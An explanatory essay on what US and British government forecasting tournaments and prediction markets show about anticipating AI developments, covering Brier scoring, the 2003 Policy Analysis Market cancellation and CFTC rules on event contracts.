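# What government forecasting experiments show about anticipating AI developments

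## Forecasting markets, tournaments and how accuracy is scored

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their answers into one probability. Since 2001, parts of the US and British governments have experimented with it, mostly to try to improve intelligence analysis. Typical questions were whether a leader would lose power, a war would start or a technology would arrive by some date. Governments now face the same kinds of questions about AI, such as whether AI systems will gain a dangerous ability before a law about it takes effect. Whether the experiments can help answer those questions depends largely on what they measured and how they measured it.

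British intelligence assessments express likelihood in words like "unlikely" and "probable", and a published yardstick ties each word to an approximate probability. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, the words are meant to stop readers from taking a judgement as more precise than it is, since most such judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Some risks can be calculated from data: *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, puts an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, a figure that comes from counting deaths. The chance that a particular government falls next year cannot be calculated this way, so forecasters have to use judgement. A single judgement is very hard to fault, because if an event happens after a forecast of 10%, the forecaster may have been wrong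 or merely unlucky. Telling the two apart requires many numerical forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### From many opinions to one probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at $0.60. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects the contract to pay $0.70 on average, so they expect to gain $0.10 by buying it. A trader who thinks the event is 50% likely expects to gain the same amount by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and people read the price where the two balance as a probability, so $0.60 means 60%. *From Analysis to Probability* (Travin, 2026) includes this link between price and likelihood in its definition of a prediction market. The term for these contracts in US commodities law is "event contract".

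A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar five years from now is worth about $0.78 today, so a contract on a sure thing that far off could trade well below $1. Traders with more money also move the price more. The later government markets used play money, meaning points with no cash value. This removes the gambling, but traders still can't use points elsewhere while they are tied up in a question that is slow to resolve.

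Some markets let traders link one question to another. SciCast, a US-funded market in science and technology questions, had a sample question about Amazon delivering packages by drone, with a 2017 deadline. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) explains that any forecaster could add a question about rulings by the US aviation regulator, link it to the drone question and adjust the strength of the link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of a favourable ruling, and that the chance of drone deliveries is 50% with that ruling and 5% without it. The overall chance of drone deliveries is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%, and it rises to 50% as soon as a favourable ruling is made. A question about how likely one event is if another happens is called a conditional question.

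Participants in a prediction poll state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and revise them as news comes in. A formula then combines their forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes a typical version, run by the policy research organisation RAND. Each participant enters a probability from 0 to 100% and a short written reason. The crowd forecast starts as the plain average, and the operators later switch to more sophisticated formulas, such as one that gives more weight to people with better records. For example, three forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90% average 70%, but if the third person's record earns double weight, the result is 75%.

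That weighting is meant to fix a weakness of the plain average that a market, in theory, does not have. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency and the funder of most of the official tournaments, has said that averaging cancels out individual biases but also tends to dilute better-informed opinions, whereas a market gives more influence to users who are more accurate. Traders who are often right accumulate money or points, so they can bet more next time.

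Either method can be used in a forecasting tournament, where individuals or teams answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. IARPA offered a $200,000 prize for its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge and invited individuals and teams to compete for about seven months with methods for combining crowd forecasts and other data. Organisers also use tournaments to find talented forecasters. Researchers use "superforecaster" to mean someone whom organisers selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments.

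### The Brier score

Most tournaments rank people by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Published accuracy scores are not always comparable because researchers calculate them differently. Some add the squared gaps between forecast and result for both outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Others report absolute error, which is the gap without squaring.

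| Forecast and outcome | Brier score | Brier score summed over both outcomes | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, event happens | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, event does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, either way | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bottom row is a baseline for yes-or-no questions. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, so an average of 0.25 shows no skill (or 0.50 under the doubled convention).

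Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely. Stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to certainty gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse, and no other answer beats 0.8 either. Under absolute error, the honest answer has an expected error of 0.32 and the exaggerated one 0.20, so forecasters in a contest scored that way would do best to round everything to 0 or 100%. Absolute error is still fine for describing how far off some forecasts were.

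Questions stay open for weeks or months, so organisers usually score a forecaster's standing probability each day and average the scores. Someone who says 50% for five days and 90% for the next five, on an event that then happens, gets the average of 0.25 and 0.01, which is 0.13. Forecasters therefore get better scores if they are right early. Questions also differ in difficulty, and a person who answers only easy ones will look very accurate. For that reason, the RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked people on a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd.

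### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. The three invented forecasters below answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen.

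| Forecaster | Stated probability | Number of questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| C | 0% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| C | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| C | 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Forecaster A knows that about three in ten events of this kind happen, so A gives each of the 100 events a 30% chance. A is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help an official decide which events to worry about. Forecaster B is just as well calibrated but also gives likely events higher probabilities than unlikely ones. Forecaster C ranks the events in the same order as B but is overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0% and 100%.

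Their Brier scores are 0.210 for A, 0.134 for B and 0.148 for C, so C, who is overconfident, comfortably beats A, who is calibrated but uninformative. A forecaster who knows only the overall frequency scores 0.210. Sorting lowers both B's and C's scores by 0.076, but overconfidence raises C's by 0.014. A study that reports only calibration therefore leaves out sorting, the larger of the two effects here. A Brier score alone doesn't show how hard the questions were, so it needs to be compared with the base rate, another group of forecasters or a rival method.

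### What makes a question scorable

Forecasts can be scored this way only if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. A minister might well ask "Will Iran be more aggressive?", but that question can't be scored because it gives no date and no earlier period for comparison. Two reasonable people could look at the same year of events and give opposite answers. A scorable question would be "Will Iran test an intercontinental ballistic missile by 31 December 2027?", which specifies an actor, an act and a deadline.

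Even that needs more detail. Forecasters need to know whether a launch that fails after ten seconds counts as a test, whether a satellite launch using much the same technology counts, and whether to rely on Tehran's account or Washington's. The written rules and sources that decide such things are called the resolution criteria, and resolving a question means applying them and declaring the answer. For example, after Britain suspended trade talks with Israel in May 2025, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked its users when the talks would resume. The rules for its question, *When will the UK officially announce that it has resumed talks* (2025), required an announcement by someone officially authorised to speak for the British government. A newspaper story quoting an unnamed diplomat would not have been enough, even if it was accurate.

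Someone still has to judge unclear cases. On RAND's platform, the background notes to a question often named a database as the authority or described borderline cases in advance, but staff had sole discretion over the final answer. That is a small weakness for a question about a missile test, but probably a bigger one for questions about AI, where words such as "autonomous" or "human-level" have no agreed test. Precise questions can also be too narrow. The missile question covers only a small part of what the minister wanted to know, and even a perfect forecast of it could leave the original worry largely unresolved.

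### The official programmes

The programmes differ in purpose as much as in method. IARPA's big tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), aimed to find better ways to draw out, weight and combine the judgements of many intelligence analysts (IARPA, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*). In practice, thousands of amateurs took part, answering about five hundred questions between 2011 and 2015. One example the psychologist Philip Tetlock gives in *Superforecasting* (2015) is whether Russia and China would hold joint naval exercises in the Mediterranean within six months. IARPA's ForeST programme, which paid for SciCast, applied the idea to milestones in science and technology.

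The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was meant to address a different problem, that analysts have more data than they can read. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes the goal as combining human reasoning with machines that process data quickly. Unlike the other programs, FOCUS dealt with the past, specifically how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. Because no one can rerun history to check, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions inside complex simulations.

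Britain's Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting tournament for officials. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) described civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies working through 30 to 40 live questions at a time, using only public information. The programme closest to AI policy began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It then became INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the company that built the platform. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022), the laboratory's chief scientist, told forecasters that US policymakers would define the questions and that American competitiveness in AI would be among the first topics. The programme last ran at RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which is now a read-only archive.

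| Programme | Dates | Sponsor or host | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 2001–2003 | US Department of Defense | Planned market on Middle East politics, cancelled before trading began |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) | 2010–2020 | US intelligence community | Classified play-money market |
| ACE | Tournament 2011–2015 | IARPA | Tournament on geopolitical questions |
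| ForeST/SciCast | SciCast launched January 2014 | IARPA; George Mason University | Market with linked questions on science and technology |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | August 2017–May 2020 | IARPA | Human and machine forecasts combined |
| FOCUS | Planned start July 2018 | IARPA | Counterfactual forecasts in simulations |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Website from April 2020 | UK government | Tournament for officials and allies |
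| Foretell, then INFER, then RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2020; 2022; 2024, since closed | Georgetown; University of Maryland; RAND | Prediction poll on technology and security policy |

### AI decisions that depend on a forecast

INFER offered its forecasts to government for early warning, assessing risk and allocating resources. All three uses have counterparts in AI policy, and each requires different things from a forecast.

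A safety threshold is a level of capability above which a developer must meet extra requirements, such as running more tests before releasing a model. If such a rule takes two years to draft and bring into force, the regulator needs to know how likely models are to pass that level within two years. Even an excellent forecast for 2040 would not help with that decision. The forecast must cover the capability named in the rule and come early enough for the regulator to act on it.

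An agency choosing between funding research on AI-assisted cyberattacks and research on AI-assisted biological weapons needs to know which would reduce the danger more. Conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of a serious attack with and without the funding, can mislead it. Agencies tend to spend where danger is already growing, so forecasters who know this may correctly give a higher chance of an attack if the research is funded, even if the funding helps.

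The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting with members of Congress at which participants discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, along with "no-regrets" actions the US government could take. A true no-regrets action is worth taking whatever happens, so it hardly needs a forecast, but more expensive preparations do. If a measure costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $200 million, it pays for itself once the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. An official should therefore take the measure whether the chance is 30% or 60%, but should take it at 8% and not at 2%. The Brier score, however, penalizes a forecaster an average of 0.09 for saying 30% when the true chance is 60%, and only 0.0036 for saying 2% when it is 8%. A tournament could therefore rank its forecasters quite fairly while giving very little weight to the error that matters most to the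 official.

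## The 2003 cancellation of the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market, the earliest of the official programmes, never produced any forecasts, so its accuracy can't be measured. The Pentagon cancelled it on 29 July 2003, about a month before trading was due to start and one day after two senators held a press conference about it. The senators objected mainly to what people would bet on and who might be betting. Officials who want forecasts about dangerous uses of AI could face the same objections.

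### What DARPA planned

The market grew out of research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative projects for the US military. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, tells its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Earlier studies had found that markets could predict elections, film sales and the weather better than existing institutions, and in 2001 DARPA invited firms to show that markets also worked on military problems. The programme later became FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. Net Exchange, one of two small firms that won contracts, called its project the Policy Analysis Market.

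In May 2003 DARPA described its FutureMAP program in the *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). One strand would use markets of 15 to 20 invited participants to estimate the chances of failures in national infrastructure. Another, which became the Policy Analysis Market, would let a wide range of people trade. DARPA listed several uses, including predicting when new technologies would emerge and how they would affect national security, which is close to what AI policy needs. But its worked example was the question "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?"

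The Net Exchange team wanted to forecast instability around the world but settled for the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that would judge outcomes in each country, charged a high price. InternetNews's *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* lists the eight countries as Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. Other contracts would cover the US economy, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. Traders could also bet on combinations, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

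In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen real-money trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team had considered running the market inside government, but moving money between agencies raised legal problems, and no single agency was interested enough. By July the team planned to give 100 testers $100 each, let them trade from 1 September and open the market to the public on 1 January 2004. It had $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

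*DARPA's FutureMAP* (Wolf, 2003), a blog post from the day of the cancellation, reproduced the registration terms from the market's website. Traders would deposit their own money and start trading on 1 October. The limit would be 1,000 traders at first, rising to at least 10,000 by January. The site also had a sample trading screen, to which the president of Net Exchange had added some eye-catching contracts, including ones on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea.

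### The press conference and the fight over surveillance

Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan came across the project while looking for government waste. At their 28 July press conference, Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). Dorgan read out the Arafat and North Korea contracts, along with one on the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden told reporters that they were relying on the website alone. In the Senate that day, Dorgan said he had suspected the project was a spoof from The Onion, and he threatened to cut off its funding (Dorgan, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003).

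The next morning the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about rebuilding Iraq (*Iraq*, 2003). The Washington Times (2003) reported that he had learned of the market from a newspaper on the way there, and that he told the senators the Pentagon would end the project, which had taken two years of work. Hanson complains that in the day or so between the accusations and the cancellation, nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were correct or whether the team could simply drop the offending contracts.

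The market belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, whose head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, was notorious for the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran. A defence official told The Washington Times (2003) that this history had made it too hard for Poindexter's unorthodox ideas to get a dispassionate hearing. Poindexter left on 29 August. According to Route Fifty's *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects* (2003), he blamed the political climate and ignorance about the programmes in his resignation letter.

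The same office ran Total Information Awareness, a project to search many databases for signs of terrorist planning. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003), a briefing for Congress, dates the controversy over the project to late 2002. Wyden had already written a law to stop DARPA from deploying the system without Congress's approval. The Senate's defence spending bill removed all the office's money, including FutureMAP's, but the House's bill did not. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) describes the two senators' plan to make the Senate version prevail. The market gave them a strong argument for cutting the money. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), a press release from Wyden's office, presents the market's cancellation as a step towards closing the whole surveillance programme.

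Two months later, all the office's research ended, so the 100 testers might have had only about a month of trading even if nobody had noticed the website. This is uncertain, because the scandal may have helped end the office's funding.

The organisers promised that DARPA would never learn traders' identities. Wyden, though a critic of government surveillance, objected that this would let terrorists trade anonymously.

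Most of the press sided with the senators at first. *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a list on Hanson's university web pages, includes headlines such as "Gambling on terror" and "Pentagon battiness". *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, a later draft paper by Hanson, compared the impression that 396 articles gave of the market with six signs of how well informed each article was. These included its length, the prestige of the publication, how long after the uproar it appeared and whether it mentioned anyone with first-hand knowledge. Better-informed articles were more favourable. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), had similarly noticed that the daily press was scornful and that publications that came out less often were more sympathetic.

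This is weak evidence that the critics were wrong. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the market's designers, so an article that mentioned them probably included their defence of it. Later articles may have been more favourable because people were less angry. Some well-informed people were also hostile to the market, including the Nobel prize-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote a Los Angeles Times article titled "Terrorism: There's No Futures in It".

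### The objections and the replies

Wyden mainly argued that betting on terrorism is morally wrong, however well it predicts. Hanson replied in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* that the team had never intended trading in individual attacks, and he blamed the website's "unfortunate examples". A year later, the political scientists Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, still described the project as a way to bet on events that included terrorist attacks. Hanson's reply also left part of the complaint unanswered, because the plan did include contracts on American military casualties. Dorgan attacked these contracts at a second press conference, recorded in *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003), while American soldiers were dying in Iraq.

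A better reply is that people already profit from harm. Anyone who holds oil futures when a war starts may gain from it, and nobody thinks they are responsible for the war. If a market's price led to a useful warning, fewer people would die. But someone can accept these points and still think a government should not set up the payouts. Evidence about accuracy will not change their mind, though removing the payouts might. Dorgan also asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about a Pentagon website that took bets on his overthrow. Intelligence analysts presumably estimate such risks too, but they do it in private.

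Wyden also worried that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. In his example, a contract on an assassination costs five cents at first and pays a dollar if the killing happens. Hanson told Nextgov that the site would have capped each bet at $100. That buys 2,000 contracts at five cents each, so an assassin could collect at most $2,000, and less in practice because buying pushes up the price. This is too little to fund much terrorism, and the same person could make far more by betting against airline shares. The purchases might also serve as a warning, although Wyden said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI.

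This reply holds only while the market stays small. One person could open several accounts, because registration required little more than a username and a deposit. The organisers also hoped to attract thousands of traders, and people with valuable information may not bother to trade for tens of dollars.

A terrorist might also trade to mislead. Dorgan (2003), in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter to The Washington Post, argued that the market invited such manipulation. In the agency's press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA's director gave the same risk as a reason for withdrawing. Misleading the market partly conflicts with profiteering, because an attacker who buys contracts to make money moves the price towards the truth, whereas one who sells them to hide a plot loses money when the attack comes. The Net Exchange team had begun laboratory experiments on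 manipulation at the outset because so many people raised the concern. Low betting limits restrict how far one account can move a price, but they equally restrict the traders who would correct it.

Dorgan's letter also called the information useless, and cited the dot-com crash and Enron's collapse as cases where markets had failed. Supporters could cite the good record of election markets, but two sympathetic economists quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) had reservations. Joyce Berg, who helped run an election market at the University of Iowa, said that "there has to be information to aggregate", and Eric Zitzewitz of Stanford thought the Pentagon's market might be useful only if it drew enough people with information. Millions of voters each know something about an election, but only a handful of people know about a terrorist plot, and most of them will not be trading.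 This objection seems stronger for predicting assassinations than for predicting economic growth in Turkey.

DARPA's director asked in the press release whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. Suppose an attack is 60% likely if the authorities do nothing and 10% likely if they act, and they act whenever the price is above 30 cents. If the price is 60 cents, they act and the contract is worth 10 cents, but if the price is 10 cents, they do nothing and it is worth 60. Any price above or below 30 cents is therefore wrong, and a trader who correctly spots a plot loses money when the police stop it. Separate contracts for what happens if the authorities act and if they do not would partly solve this problem, and the team's planned combinations allowed for something similar. Prediction polls have the same problem, because a forecaster who says 60%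 gets a bad score when the warning prevents the attack.

### Why later programmes escaped the same reaction

Later official programmes did not let people stake cash, and none drew a comparable outcry. Some, such as Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, were closed to the public, but ACE was open to amateurs. Forecasters still answered questions about violence, such as whether wars would start.

Two other markets from 2003 are useful comparisons. Neoteric Technologies, the other firm in FutureMAP, was already running a market on how many days each month the government would spend at each terrorism threat level. According to Wolf, it used a fictitious currency called "Info$". Tradesports, an Irish betting site, took real-money bets on when Saddam Hussein would fall, and Zitzewitz told IEEE Spectrum that about $1.5 million had probably changed hands before the Iraq war.

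| Market or tournament | US government funding | Cash stakes | Subject | Comparable outcry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | Yes | Planned | Instability, casualties, sample contract on an assassination | Yes |
| Neoteric's threat-level market | Yes | No | Official terrorism alerts | No |
| Tradesports | No | Yes | War and the fall of Saddam Hussein | No |
| ACE | Yes | No | Geopolitics, including wars | No |

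Of the four cases, only the Policy Analysis Market combined government money with the chance of a cash profit from violence. That fits Dorgan's letter, which called it "morally bankrupt for a government agency to make a profitable game" of people's deaths. But four cases are too few to prove that this combination led to the cancellation. Poindexter's involvement, the surveillance row and the Arafat example may also have contributed, as may the timing, less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Public attitudes to betting may also have changed since then. The host of the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* notes that the commercial markets Kalshi and Polymarket have taken off in recent years.

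The case shows that a forecasting programme can be cancelled for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, but it gives no evidence about how accurate the forecasts would have been. Hanson (2007) calls the market "a thwarted experiment" in the subtitle of *The Policy Analysis Market*. That seems fair, because the trial with 100 testers would have given the first real evidence on whether the forecasts were any good.

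### Which AI questions would revive the objections

If a government ran a cash market on whether an AI-assisted attack will kill at least 100 people by the end of 2028, it would face every objection raised in 2003. Traders would profit from deaths, an attacker could trade, and someone could sell contracts to make the danger look small. Traders might also have little information, since the people planning such an attack would keep quiet. Asking for the total number of deaths from AI-enabled attacks instead would not help much, because Dorgan objected to a casualty count as well as to the assassination contract.

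An unpaid prediction poll largely removes the first two problems. Nobody makes money from people's deaths, and an attacker gains at most a better ranking. Prizes for accuracy bring the problems back a little, but if a prize depends on many questions, nobody has much reason to want one particular attack.

Polls may be easier to manipulate than markets, however, because a trader who pushes a price the wrong way risks money, while a poll participant risks only their score. Suppose 20 honest forecasters each put the chance of an attack at 40%, and five employees of an AI company that opposes regulation enter 1%. The plain average drops to about 32%. If a costly safety rule depended on the forecast staying above 35%, those five would have blocked it. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records would make this harder, unless the five had built up good records first.

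Removing the money doesn't deal with Dorgan's point about the king of Jordan either. If a government published a 15% chance that a named company's model would help to kill people, the company would surely protest, and so might the country where it was based. Questions about when a model will pass a particular test should cause much less trouble. FutureMAP's plan to forecast new technologies was in the same report to Congress as the bioweapons example, and the senators attacked the bioweapons example. An agency could keep its poll on more sensitive questions closed to outsiders, as Britain does, but that would exclude many of the people who build AI systems. Berg told IEEE Spectrum in 2003 that a market like the Pentagon's should invite experts, but that excluding anyone might be a mistake because "you don't always know who has useful information".

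## Laws and regulations on event contracts

US law restricts forecasting mainly when people stake money on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, enforces the main statute, the Commodity Exchange Act. According to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule the CFTC proposed in June, the Act's definition of a "swap" includes any contract whose payment depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. That includes contracts on nearly every AI development a policymaker might ask about.

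An exchange that offers event contracts to the general public must register with the CFTC, but it does not need permission for each contract. It can list a new contract the business day after certifying that the contract complies with the law. It must also avoid contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation" and monitor trading.

Two small non-profit markets operate instead under no-action letters, in which the regulator's staff promise not to recommend enforcement as long as the operator meets certain conditions. The letters do not change the law. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which University of Iowa business faculty run for teaching and research, received the first one in 1992. That letter limits how many traders can use the market at once and how much each can risk. PredictIt, a political market, got its letter in 2014. It also caps each trader's risk and can offer contracts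 only on economic indicators and on political questions that do not involve war, terrorism or assassination. PredictIt could therefore probably offer a contract on whether Congress will pass an AI law, but not on how well an AI model will score on a test.

### The 2010 provision and the Kalshi case

In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend revenue of the film *Takers*. A month later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, which removed box-office receipts from the Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a commodity. Nobody ever traded the contracts. Dodd-Frank also gave the CFTC a general power to block event contracts.

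Under that provision, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reproduces, the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves one of five activities:

- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming

The CFTC can add similar activities by regulation, but by June 2026 it had never done so.

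Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told the Senate that it would prevent markets that let people "profit from devastating events". Senators had raised much the same objection in 2003. She also wanted to stop gambling, and gave a contract on the Super Bowl as an example with no real commercial purpose. In April 2026, Lincoln, no longer a senator, wrote to the CFTC from her consulting firm that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hospitality. She still thought the CFTC should prohibit contracts on specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people and military operations.

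The statute leaves unclear whether the CFTC has to judge each contract separately and what it means for a contract to "involve" an activity. The CFTC's 2011 regulation seemed to settle both questions strictly by barring exchanges from offering any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" a listed activity. In 2012 the CFTC used the regulation to block the exchange Nadex from offering contracts on US elections, on the grounds that they amounted to gaming.

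Kalshi, a registered exchange, challenged this approach. In June 2023 it certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress, and the CFTC blocked them that September. The CFTC reasoned that buying such a contract is betting on an election, that betting is gaming, and that many states outlaw betting on elections. It also argued that the contracts could encourage people to spread misinformation about a candidate's chances.

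Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the election contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. The CFTC had applied those terms to the act of trading the contracts, but Cobb applied them to the underlying event, an election, which is neither a game nor illegal. She did not decide whether the contracts are in the public interest, because that question arises only if a contract involves a listed activity. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

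The ruling matters beyond elections. Under the CFTC's earlier reasoning, almost any contract could count as gaming, including one on an AI model's test scores, because anyone who buys an event contract stakes money on something uncertain.

### The 2026 rules

In 2024, while the Kalshi case was in court, the CFTC proposed a categorical ban on contracts involving the listed activities. Under Chairman Michael Selig, the agency withdrew that proposal in February 2026 and asked the public for ideas in March. Eight senators asked it to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, terrorism and sport, but trading firms and an industry coalition opposed blanket bans.

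The proposal of 10 June largely took the industry's side. It adopted Cobb's reading, under which a contract involves an activity only if something that happens within that activity determines the payout. The CFTC gave the example of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict there involves war, but a contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, because it pays out on a measurement of commercial shipping, even though a war would change that measurement. Similarly, a contract on whether someone commits murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court convicts a fraudster does not, because a conviction is lawful.

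The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that it kept this definition of "involve". A contract that meets the definition then faces a public-interest test. As EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes it, the CFTC will weigh several factors together:

- how useful the contract is for hedging and for discovering prices
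- whether there could be problems in settling it
- how easily someone could manipulate it or disrupt the market
- whether traders could misuse confidential information
- how much strain it would put on the exchange's compliance systems

No listed activity leads to an automatic ban, but the CFTC expects to find that the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest.

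The CFTC has to start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing. The exchange receives written concerns by day 15 of the review and can reply by day 30 with changes or safeguards. Staff may make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can answer it by day 70, and the commissioners may issue an order by day 90. If they issue no order, the contract can stay on the market. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, in February 2027 at the earliest.

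Under this timetable, a contract can expire before the CFTC's deadline for issuing an order. The CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review, but it acknowledged in June that the statute does not require the exchange to agree. If an exchange lists a contract on whether an attack will happen by 31 May, and the review starts on 10 March, the deadline for an order is 8 June, after the contract has expired. The CFTC considers this an unavoidable result of how Congress wrote the statute, and expects some exchanges to suspend trading voluntarily.

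### The dispute with the states

States license and tax sports betting, but registered exchanges offer sports contracts in all fifty states without state gambling licences. According to Gayed, state regulators have responded with cease-and-desist orders and court challenges. The two sides disagree over whether a federally registered contract on a football game is a financial product or a bet.

The CFTC argues that Congress gave it exclusive authority over these markets, for futures in 1974 and for swaps in 2010, so that exchanges would not face fifty sets of state rules. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, supported this view in a 2026 case involving Kalshi, writing that the Act gives the CFTC "exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts". The CFTC has also filed a brief in the Ninth Circuit supporting another exchange against Nevada.

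In October the CFTC tried to write its position into regulation, aiming to put sports, politics and culture contracts outside states' authority (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). One measure, which took effect on publication, excludes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. Another, still a proposal, would explicitly include event contracts in it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The exclusion probably answers the objection that if any payment that depends on an event with economic consequences is a swap, then an ordinary bet with a bookmaker looks like one too, and the bookmaker should have registered with the CFTC.

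The regulations have not ended the dispute. Exchanges still faced lawsuits from states when the CFTC approved its final rule in December. Tribal governments also have a stake. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the CFTC's definition of gaming bears on how courts divide authority among states, tribes and the federal government.

The dispute over whether states can apply their gambling laws to registered exchanges is mostly about sports, but its outcome could also affect AI contracts. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control. If courts let states apply such laws to these exchanges, a contract on an AI benchmark could be legal under federal rules but illegal in New Hampshire.

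### Officials and other insiders

Dodd-Frank also bars federal employees and members of Congress from trading futures or swaps for personal gain on non-public information they get through their jobs. An official who knows that the government is about to restrict a model's release therefore cannot lawfully bet on the release date. The ban covers only the use of inside information, so the same official could lawfully trade other AI contracts. To enforce the ban, the government has to establish what the official knew.

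The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reported in June 2026 that members of Congress had introduced several bipartisan bills to restrict trading by people with access to non-public information, but that none had become law. That week, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work.

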